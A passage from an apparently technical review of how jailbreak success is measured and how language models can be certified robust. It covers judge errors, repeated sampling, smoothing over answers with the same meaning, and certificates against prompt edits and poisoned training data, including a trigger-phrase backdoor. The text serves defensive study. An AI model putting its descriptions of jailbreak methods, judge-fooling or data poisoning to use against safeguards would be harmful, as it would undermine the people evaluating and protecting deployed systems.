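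People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for these counts, but it also reports that the lowest rating was the most common, so the counts are probably right.) The first judge was therefore wrong about almost four out of five of the attacks it reported as successful.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from such errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attack that tries 10,000 times per request will produce about ten false successes, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful).

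This correction can only lower a success rate. The audit contains no harmful answers that the first judge missed, so it cannot show how many successes go uncounted.

The audit proposes several remedies:

- Correct success rates for precision, as in the comparison above.
- Collect several flagged answers for each request. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, one flagged answer is a real success 22% of the time, while five contain at least one real success 71% of the time.
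- Test on requests that judges handle well. A selection of 41 requests, named ReliableBench, raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a figure that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.
- Test new judges on hard cases. A second collection, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges got right.

Each remedy for unreliable success rates has a drawback. Judges often repeat the same mistake on the same request, so five flagged answers are weaker evidence than calculated. Restricting a test to the 41 easiest requests leaves out the harms that judges find hard to recognize, and judges are still wrong three times in ten on the requests that remain. A majority vote among judges is also unreliable. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that all the other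 judges had got wrong.

Other evaluations had better results, though they tested easier material or reported less. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with people on 300 answers to harmful requests in ten languages. People marked 136 answers as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. The totals are close, but GPT-4o and the people could still have disagreed about most of the answers. *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn test, found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake much less often but agreed with people less overall than Llama Guard did. Such errors would carry over to any certificate that relies on a judge's verdicts.

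An attacker can also use an answer to attack the judge that reads it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models. The judges rated the quality of translations, summaries, code and answers to knowledge questions, and the attacker could change only the text being rated. Many attacks raised the score of a poor answer. No single defence was best for robustness, normal accuracy and efficiency, and the results depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. The study did not cover verdicts on harmfulness, so its rates don't carry over to jailbreaks. But it shows that a high score may reflect a successful attack on the judge instead of on the model under test.

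### Answers that comply but do not help

The people in the audit rated whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work. Malicious code that doesn't run could still get a 5. The StrongREJECT rubric is not much stricter on this point. It gives an answer the score

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A detailed, confident recipe with the wrong ingredients can get the full score of 1, unless the judge knows enough chemistry to find it unconvincing.

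Testing whether harmful instructions work would take experts and would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to break the refusal and checked the answers. They separate two measures:

- The success rate is the share of questions that get any answer other than a refusal.
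- The utility is the share of those answers that are correct.

The "jailbreak tax" is the accuracy lost relative to the original model, before anyone taught it to refuse:

(original accuracy − utility) / original accuracy.

The tax reached 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, but after one attack with a tax of 91%, it solved about 8% of those it answered. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so an attack can break a refusal without damaging the answer. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. On mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, two attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku in over 99% of cases, while accuracy fell by up to 26% depending on the attack.

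In one example, a jailbroken model explained its calculation in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that checks for compliance would count the attack as a success, but someone who relied on the answer would fail.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on scientific questions when jailbroken, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on tasks that required more reasoning than on tasks that mainly required recall. The two studies used different attacks, questions and models, which may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues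 advise developers not to count on lost accuracy when they argue that a leading model is safe.

Whether an answer must be correct for an attack to succeed depends on the harm. A wrong recipe for a nerve agent may not work, but a threatening message or a letter full of false accusations does harm without being technically accurate. For requests like the last two, whether the model complied is close to the right measure of success.

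### One attempt or a thousand

Chatbots normally pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request may get a refusal now and a harmful answer later. Let p be the probability that a single answer to a given request is harmful. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

and the probability that all K answers are harmful is p^K. For ten attempts:

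| Harmful answers per attempt | At least one in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Which column matters depends on the user. Someone who can recognize a good answer needs only one, but ten different recipes are less useful to someone who can't tell which ones work. The operator of a public service may care most about the rate per attempt. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and users send a million requests a day, the service gives about ten harmful answers daily.

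Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition without any attack. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their harmful requests when they sent each one once. They then sent each request 100 times, with the same wording and a common default setting for randomness. The Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. The figure was 80% by the classifier and 100% by the keyword check, partly because some answers were incoherent text that contained no refusal. One author read the answers and informally estimated the figure at about 42%. The inputs were never altered, so a definition that only compares outputs for altered inputs would miss these failures.

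*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses the opposite criterion, counting a jailbreak as successful only if it passes all k evaluations. Raising k from one to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, though these figures are rough because the test set had only ten requests. The drop vanished when the team removed the judge's randomness, so it measures how often the judge's verdicts change rather than how reliably the model gives harmful answers.

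An attack's average success rate on one attempt does not determine its success rate over many. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request on each attempt, while another always gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 100 and never to the others. The attack's success rate on one attempt is 1% for both models. After 1,000 attempts at each request, it has succeeded on almost all requests to the first model but still only 1% of requests to the second.

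Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, took this variation into account. They tested three automated attacks on 159 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. Here are the measured rates for GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge:

| Attack | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
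|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 98.8% | 100.0% |

With a single attempt, ADV-LLM did better than text augmentation, but by 15 attempts it did worse. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal between two other attacks when they changed the number of attempts, though they also changed how one attack searched.

Making 1,000 attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues looked for a way to predict the rate from 100. Using each request's observed success rate as p in the formula for K attempts underestimates the risk, because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a p of zero. If its true p is 0.2%, it has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

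They assume instead that the values of p for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts from the first attempts. For large numbers of attempts, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks as a power of that number. If A(n) is the success rate after n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α,

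where α comes from the fit. With a rate of 70% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 88%. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts missed the measured rates by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

These predictions are about the judge's verdicts. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the model's answer and the judge's verdict as a single random attempt, so an occasional false alarm counts towards p just as a harmful answer does. With another judge, text augmentation scored 88.6% instead of 92.6% after 1,000 attempts, and the team did not check either figure against human labels.

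Repeated sampling can break a model even without an attack, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unaltered requests as many times as the altered ones. On Llama 2, no unaltered request succeeded when sent once, but 50% succeeded within 100 attempts, according to the same Qwen3 judge. An attack that broke 45% of the requests in 100 attempts would look powerful next to the single-attempt result, but it would do worse than repeating the unaltered requests.

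## Can answers with the same meaning be certified as one class?

Randomized smoothing abstains on free text because different wordings split the vote. One solution is to group outputs that count as the same answer into equivalence classes, then certify the class as if it were a label. The certificate guarantees that the output stays in the same class, though its wording may change.

Wider classes give larger certified radii but weaker guarantees about what the answer says. Suppose a model describes copies of a stop-sign photo with added noise (σ = 0.5). It mentions a stop sign in 40% of its answers, an unspecified red sign in 35% and a speed-limit sign in 20%, and the other 5% are abusive. If we group the answers by meaning, no class has a majority and the procedure abstains. If we group them into harmful and harmless, 95% are harmless and the certified radius is 0.82, but an attacker could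 still change the answer from a stop sign to a speed-limit sign.

### Sorting answers by meaning

Most software for sorting answers by meaning comes from research on semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. A wide spread suggests that the model is unsure. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in the same class if each entails the other, so that accepting one means having to accept the other. A language model or a smaller specialized model judges the entailment. To save comparisons, the procedure given in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) checks each new answer only against the first member of each existing class.

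Judges make different kinds of mistakes depending on how they work. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools on 1,000 pairs of answers of each kind:

| Tool | Example of a pair | Same fact? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." / "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | yes | 0.29 |
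| Entailment model | "Paris" / "The capital of France is Paris." | yes | 0.27 |
| General sentence encoder | a correct answer / the same answer with its key fact changed | no | 0.91 |
| Language model's internal activations | "Paris is the capital." / "Madrid is the capital." | no | 0.87 |

Entailment models tend to split answers that have the same meaning, while the other two tools tend to merge answers that contradict each other. Splitting is the safer mistake for a certificate because it only takes votes away from the winning class, whereas merging adds votes from answers with a different meaning.

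*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's. The two groupings agreed on roughly 80% to 90% of answer pairs, so an error rate of 10% or more is realistic.

### Sorting programs by behaviour

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a computer can run them. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, but no algorithm can decide this in general. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups programs that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. Equivalent programs always end up in the same group if they are deterministic, but so do programs that differ only on untested inputs.

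A large class of equivalent programs may still be wrong, and a certificate for that class would then guarantee that the model keeps making the same mistake. Wei and his coauthors had two small models each write six programs for every problem in an easy set, and looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. In 31% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other, five or six of the programs shared the same wrong behaviour. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%, because the two models usually made different mistakes.

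Grouping also lets several models vote. Maloyan proves that if most models in a committee give the same answer, and no allowed alteration changes any of those models' answers, then no allowed alteration changes the majority vote. If each of five models independently has an 80% chance of being robust and correct on a given input, the committee is robust on at least 94% of inputs. Independence is a strong assumption, because models often learn from similar data. The theorem also requires discrete outputs that can be compared without ambiguity, so free text has to go through a judge first.

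### Counting votes for a class

Seferis and colleagues apply this strategy to models that answer questions about images. They propose three groupings:

- Harmful or harmless: a judge reads each answer and assigns it to one of two classes.
- Robot actions: a model that controls a robot chooses from a fixed list, such as "gripper-open" or "base-turn-left-slow". At most, the software has to correct typing errors.
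- Same meaning: a judge decides whether two answers are equivalent.

For the third grouping, the procedure is:

1. Make n noisy copies of the image, leave the text of the question unchanged, and collect the model's answers.
2. Start a list with the first answer and give it one vote.
3. Ask the judge whether the next answer means the same as one already on the list. If so, that entry gets another vote. If not, the answer joins the list with one vote of its own.
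4. After the last answer, return the entry with the most votes, together with its count.
5. Compute a lower bound on the class's true share of votes, and from it the certified radius, as for an ordinary label.

The procedure uses the same noisy copies to choose the winning class and count its votes, whereas Cohen and coauthors drew new copies for the count. With two fixed classes, reusing the copies at most doubles the probability of a false certificate. The effect could be larger with many possible meanings, so new copies would be safer.

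The experiments used only the harmful-or-harmless grouping, with answers classified by Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. The team sent LLaVA 1.6 requests for things like instructions for robbing a bank, each with an image that an attacker could alter. With σ = 0.5, the average radius from 100 noisy copies was about half that from 10,000 copies and about 60% of that from 1,000. On four graphics cards, 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. For at least one request, the procedure could not certify a refusal because LLaVA mostly complied even without an attack.

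Running only 100 copies makes certification practical during normal use, but the radii are small for images. Even with 10,000 copies, the sampling cap keeps them below about 1.6. Shifting every colour value in a 336-by-336-pixel picture by a single level out of 255 is a change of length 2.3. The certificates therefore cover only very faint changes, or changes confined to a small part of the picture.

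### What the judge's mistakes do to the certificate

Let p be the true share of noisy answers in the winning class, and q the share that the judge puts there. Seferis and colleagues assume that there are only two kinds of answer, and that the judge mistakes each for the other at the same rate ε, which is below one half. Then q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

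With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this gives p = 0.944. The correction raises the share because a class with most of the answers loses more votes to the judge's mistakes than it gains.

The result depends on the errors being symmetric. If the judge wrongly splits off a share a of the answers that belong to the class, and wrongly merges a share b of those that don't, then

p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

A judge that only merges, with a = 0 and b = 0.05, gives p = 0.895, which is below even the uncorrected 0.9, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. In general, the uncorrected share is safe only if b/a is at most q/(1 − q), which is 9 for q = 0.9. An entailment model that mostly splits probably meets this condition, but a sentence encoder that merges contradictory answers could easily fail it.

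The assumption also changes the certified radius. These are the values for q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error:

| Assumption about the judge | True share p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Splits and merges at the same rate of 5% | 0.944 | 0.80 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0.900 | 0.64 |
| Never splits, merges 5% of the other answers | 0.895 | 0.63 |
| Wrong on at most 5% of all noisy answers, in any direction | at least 0.850 | at least 0.52 |

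The last row applies when nobody knows which way the judge errs. In the worst case, all of its mistakes are wrong merges, so p is at least q minus the error rate. With a 15% error rate, which is realistic for judgments of meaning, p could be as low as 0.75, and the radius falls to 0.34. The symmetric formula gives p = 1.07 for the same figures, but a share can't exceed 1, so the assumption of symmetric errors doesn't fit.

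Often only an upper limit on ε is known. Using that limit in the formula is also unsafe, because the result rises with ε and can therefore overstate p. If the limit is 5% but the judge errs 1% of the time, the formula gives 0.944 when p is 0.908. Seferis and his coauthors prove that when ε is unknown, the uncorrected q is a valid lower bound for p. This holds under their assumption of symmetric errors, but it can also fail if the judge's errors are mostly merges of answers with different meanings.

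Another difficulty is that a certificate applies to one input, while researchers usually measure a judge's error rate over many. A judge that is 95% accurate overall may still always treat "with food" and "without food" as equivalent, so its error rate on a question about how to take a medicine could be far above 5%.

### When sameness does not carry over

In an equivalence relation, if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists this property, transitivity, among its requirements for grouping texts. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that its entailment test is not strictly transitive and that its classes are therefore not unique, but reports that this caused no noticeable problem in its experiments.

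Certificates can contradict each other when a judge matches one answer with two others but does not match those two with each other. Suppose a judge accepts two travel times as equivalent if they differ by at most ten minutes. A model reads an image of a timetable and answers "60 minutes" on 30% of the noisy copies, "70 minutes" on 40% and "80 minutes" on 30%. If "60 minutes" comes first, the votes for "70 minutes" are added to it and it wins with 70%. If "80 minutes" comes first, it can win with 70% in the same way. Two runs on the same unaltered image can therefore certify two answers that the judge considers different. Ordinary smoothing rules this out because two separate classes cannot both hold a majority, but here the classes overlap.

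One remedy is to fix a reference answer first, then check only whether each new noisy answer matches it. Each check has a yes-or-no result, so the smoothing bound applies whether or not the judge is transitive. If the reference still matches a majority of noisy answers under attack, and the system returns an answer that also matches a majority, at least one noisy answer matches both. The returned answer is then at most two "same meaning" steps from the reference. Center smoothing similarly relies on the fact that two balls that each contain more than half of the outputs must overlap. In the timetable example, two steps are enough to get from 60 minutes to 80.

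Another remedy is to judge all pairs of answers first and then divide the answers into separate groups. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* does this with spectral clustering, which is designed to find groups with many links inside and few between them. The classes no longer overlap, but they depend on the whole sample, so an attack on the image could change the classes as well as the votes.

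### Can an attack make the judge worse?

The guarantee for the judge's verdicts doesn't require knowing the judge's error rate ε. Together, the model and the judge answer a yes-or-no question about each noisy image, and smoothing limits how many "yes" verdicts an attack on the image can remove, however often the judge is wrong. The error rate matters only for conclusions about what the answers actually mean.

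Smoothing also limits how much more often the judge can err, because "is this verdict wrong?" is a yes-or-no question too. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the noisy copies of the original image, then after a perturbation of length r it is wrong on at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, an error rate of 5% can rise to at most 13% for a perturbation of length 0.25, and to at most 26% for one of length 0.5. These limits hold only if the attacker can change just the image. An attacker who can also change the question's text may be able to produce answers on which the judge fails much more often, as audits of harm judges have found for jailbreaks.

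### When the attacker changes words

Seferis and colleagues certify robustness only to image perturbations and describe designing suitable noise for text prompts as an open problem. Existing certificates for changes to text are mostly for models that return a label. One family of methods deletes words at random. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this approach for sequence classifiers, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes.

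Suppose the system makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with probability d, and takes a vote on the label. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability dʳ, and what remains is the same as it would be without the attack. A label with a share p of the votes therefore keeps at least

p − 1 + dʳ.

For r inserted words, the bound is p·dʳ. With d = 0.9, the system has to recognize the label from a tenth of the words. If p = 0.98, the label keeps its majority under any six replacements, but seven could overturn it.

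In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of the words in longer texts, which tolerate deletion better. They prove that the certificate remains valid and report that the median number of altered texts it covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, an increase of that size corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because each extra replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by up to five million.

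Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the same idea to whether a chatbot refuses or complies. They hide a random share of the prompt's tokens from the model and train it to cope with the gaps. They report much larger radii, but these do not follow from their proof. If ρ is the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden, the proof requires the winner's share of the votes to exceed the other class's by more than 2(1 − ρ). The published theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1. The third column below gives the most edits that the proof can cover, even if all votes agree:

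| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most edits the proof allows | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The team recommends keeping 70% of the tokens, but at that setting the proof does not cover even one edit. In tests separate from the proof, one strong attack succeeded 1.2% of the time at that setting, compared with 84.2% against the undefended model.

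*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies labels and numerical answers against synonym substitutions. The method replaces random words with similar ones and uses clustering to discard altered texts whose meaning has drifted too far from the original, so it clusters inputs rather than answers. The average certified radius was 1.6 words for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 3.5 for classifying the topic of news articles and 1.2 for solving school mathematics problems.

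These radii are estimates rather than worst-case guarantees. The formula contains a factor for how often a changed word affects the prediction, and Wang and coauthors approximate it by assuming that two events are independent. The proof also requires the altered text to depend only on the words that were kept, but the substitutes are synonyms of the removed words, so an attacker's word can still influence the result. The certificate covers a shortened version of the text, which a language model produces by picking the most important words. Changing one word of the full text may change that selection.

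An attacker may alter an image and its text together. Separate certificates do not cover this, because both changes reduce the same margin of votes. If each alone could reduce a 90% share to 60%, the two together might reduce it to 30%. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They tested it on a safety filter, using memes whose picture and text are harmless separately but harmful together. Among the 100 of 400 memes that at least one method could certify, the "unsafe" verdict survived an average of 3.07 appended tokens. With one appended token, it also survived image changes up to an average length of 3.76. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens. Certification took about 500 seconds per meme.

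A low threshold makes these figures possible. The filter classifies a meme as unsafe if the model flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies, so an attacker has to prevent almost every warning. The noise overwrites each appended token with a probability of 25%, so it removes all three of an attacker's tokens in only 1.6% of the copies. That share is too small to win a majority vote but far above the threshold. The drawback is that a harmless meme also counts as unsafe if noise causes false alarms at a rate above this threshold. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies text-only models in a similar way, but it guarantees only that the model does not output the word "sure".

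None of these guarantees cover paraphrases, since rewording a sentence can change most of its words. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to rephrase questions so that they keep their meaning but get wrong answers. The rephrasing model learned on one set of questions with one small model, yet its paraphrases also caused wrong answers on other datasets and from larger models. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on a single paraphrase, but for many questions they had answered correctly, they got at least one of five paraphrases wrong.

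### Equivalence at every step of a pipeline

If paraphrasing a prompt doesn't change its meaning, then prompts should be grouped into equivalence classes, just as answers are. Priami (2026) builds a theory on this idea in *GenOS* for systems that write code. Such a system turns a prompt into a contract (a precise statement of what the program must do), generates a program, checks it, and accepts or rejects it. Each step is random, so Priami compares the probabilities of classes rather than of single outputs.

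Whether two outputs are equivalent depends on what the observer records. If it records only the returned value, two sorting programs are equivalent when both return the sorted list. If it also records whether the program changed the original list, a program that sorts a copy is not equivalent to one that sorts the list in place. A guarantee for this stricter observer also holds for the first one, but not the other way round.

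Priami measures how far apart two distributions α and β over the classes are by their total variation distance,

½ Σ |α(u) − β(u)|,

with the sum running over all classes u. (This is a different quantity from the total variation of an image.) If the distance is 0.1, no event that the observer can see differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points. The defect of a step is the largest distance that can arise between its outputs for two equivalent inputs. Along a pipeline, the distances add up at worst. If two prompts lead to contracts that are 0.02 apart, and the later steps have defects of 0.03 and 0.05, the final results are at most 0.10 apart. An event with a probability of 30% for one prompt then has a probability between 20% and 40% for the other.

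Estimating a defect in practice requires running the system many times on pairs of equivalent inputs. With five classes, Priami's formula requires about 30,000 runs per prompt to measure one distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A larger problem is that the defect is a maximum over all equivalent inputs, but the samples cover only the tested pairs. Priami inserts the measured value into the bound for the whole pipeline, but an attacker can choose an untested paraphrase. The resulting bound is a worst-case certificate only if a separate proof covers every equivalent input.

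Priami illustrates the theory with six sorting programs, run on all 121 lists of up to four numbers from −1, 0 and 1. Two sort a copy correctly, one sorts in place, and three are wrong. The probabilities are set by hand, so the example tests the mathematics and not a language model. Three prompts for a sorted copy, one of them a formal specification, gave the same distribution over classes, and the system accepted a program 60% of the time for each. A fourth, slightly different prompt had a 5% chance of being read as a request to sort in place. Its distance from the others was 0.05 for the contracts, 0.0275 for the programs and 0.005 for the final verdicts.

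The last and smallest distance, 0.005, hides a change that matters to the user. It is correct only if the checker compares each program with the contract the system inferred from the prompt. When the system reads the prompt as a request to sort in place, 70% of its programs do so and pass the check, compared with 60% that pass under the copy contract, so the overall acceptance rate rises by only half a percentage point. But the share of runs in which the system accepts a program that overwrites the user's original list rises from zero to 3.5%, which an observer cannot detect by recording only "accepted" or "rejected".

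## Can one certify that forbidden outputs will not appear?

When a certificate groups answers by meaning, changes of wording don't count as failures, but every change of meaning still does. Users can often accept a different answer if it isn't dangerous. Validity requires only that the output stay outside a forbidden set F under attack. Researchers have proved versions of this guarantee for attackers who tamper with training data, write the prompt, control some of the models, or plant documents for a model to read. In each case, researchers must either describe F or find a proof that doesn't need a description.

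### Poisoned training data

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker use two pairs of sentences to show when stability matters and when validity is enough. In the first pair, an instruction to add 2.3 g of CuSO4 to a solution and heat it to 60°C becomes one to pipette 2.2 g of CuSO3 and heat to 59°C. Each changed detail alters the procedure, so the guarantee has to cover every token. In the second pair, advice to clean a surface with bleach and water becomes advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. The second answer also begins with "To" instead of "You", which is harmless. A stability certificate has to rule out both changes, while a validity certificate only has to rule out the ammonia.

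The attacker in this work tampers with a limited number of training examples. The defence, which comes from earlier work on classifiers, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. Each poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model's vote. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote.

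Suppose 100 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with", and "water" gets 60 votes, "cold" gets 40 and "ammonia" none. If the attacker corrupts ten models that voted for "water" and makes them vote for "cold", the two words tie at 50, and the tie-breaking rule may change the winner. Making "ammonia" win takes many more:

1. The attacker moves 20 votes from "water" to "ammonia", which gives 40, 40 and 20.
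2. The attacker then takes votes from both leading words. After 14 more, the count is 33, 33 and 34, and "ammonia" wins.

If only 33 models were corrupted, the other 67 votes would still give either "water" or "cold" at least 34. The minimum number of corrupted models needed to force this target is therefore 34, while ten may be enough to change the output in some way. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), computes the minimum for a specific target.

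The vote on each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Suppose it takes five corrupted models to change the first token of an answer and 40 to change the tenth. The 40 applies only if the first nine tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the first token, the models may vote differently on the tenth. A stability guarantee for all ten tokens is therefore only as strong as the guarantee for the token that is easiest to change, which here takes five corrupted models.

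For a harmful phrase, the method checks each token in the context of the earlier ones and again takes the smallest figure. This is safe but more pessimistic than necessary, because the attacker needs every token of the phrase, so the largest figure is also a valid guarantee. Either way, the proof covers only one exact phrase in one context, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

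In the largest experiment, the forbidden outputs were easy to list. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools, using 500 shards of 100 examples each, and counted every other valid tool call as forbidden. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is about the most that 500 models can guarantee, so their votes must have been nearly unanimous. But the ensemble chose the right tool in only 67% of the test cases, and the certificate applies equally to wrong choices.

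Running the ensemble takes a lot of computation. On one graphics card, which ran the 500 models one after another, the response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

The second experiment concerned preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. The team divided a public collection of such pairs into 20 shards and trained three models with one to four billion parameters. The harmful targets were the collection's helpful but unsafe responses. These are the ranges across the three models with plain voting:

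| Poisoned examples | First token cannot change | Average length that cannot change | Harmful first token cannot appear | Average length before a harmful continuation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 100% | 20–25 tokens |
| 5 | 45–70% | 1.3–2.1 tokens | 96–99% | 18–22 tokens |
| 9 | 10–46% | 0.3–0.5 tokens | 26–55% | 8–9 tokens |

Validity is much easier to certify than stability, although slightly different sampling settings may explain a little of the gap. A voting rule with a run-off between the two leading tokens raised first-token stability at nine poisoned examples to 42–62%. With 20 shards, no voting rule can protect against an attacker who corrupts more than ten, because that attacker controls most of the votes.

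Ghitu and Wicker also bound how many of 100 prompts a single poisoned dataset can affect. With nine poisoned examples, this bound raises the share of prompts guaranteed safe from a harmful first token to 93–99%. I would not rely on these figures.

Under the printed formula, the attacker can corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token. That would be pointless, and the accompanying proof describes the opposite rule. The gain is also suspiciously large, because a corrupted model can vote badly on all 100 prompts at once, so the attacker hardly needs to spread the budget. The corresponding bound for stability gained less than one percentage point at nine poisoned examples.

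Voting also helped against an actual attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention, for example, Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble. The 5.7% is a measured rate rather than a certified bound, because the poisoned data reaches all 20 shards. None of the certificates cover poisoned pretraining data, which would affect every model in the ensemble, or jailbreaks, which need no poisoned data.

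### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, deal with attackers who write the prompt. They consider a chatbot for a single subject, such as health, whose operator doesn't want it to help with tax fraud or write love poems. The forbidden set F contains the off-topic answers that could do harm or that someone might want to extract. It leaves out harmless nonsense. The chatbot has a domain certificate at level ε if

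M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F,

where M(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives the answer y to the prompt x. There is no certified radius, because the attacker may use any prompt whatsoever.

Their method, VALID, compares the main model L with a small guide model G, which learns only from permitted text and never sees the prompt:

1. L proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
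2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to the prompt, and G(y), the probability that G writes it unprompted.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the system returns the answer. The operator chooses k.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system refuses.

The theorem states that, for every prompt,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

An answer y that fails the test never reaches the user. If y passes, the chance that L proposes it in any one attempt is L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the chance that the user receives y is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). The prompt x doesn't appear in this bound, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

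With k = 3, an answer passes if the main model's probability per token is at most eight times the guide's. Suppose the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.5. If the answer is about health and the guide gives each token 0.1, the ratio is 5 and the answer passes. If the answer is about tax fraud and the guide gives each token only 0.01, the ratio is 50 and the system rejects it. With T = 1, the bound for the second answer is (8 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹.

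If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to explain tax fraud, the ratio is also large, so the system rejects the explanation. To get a particular forbidden answer past the system, the attacker has to find a prompt for which the model is unlikely to give that answer.

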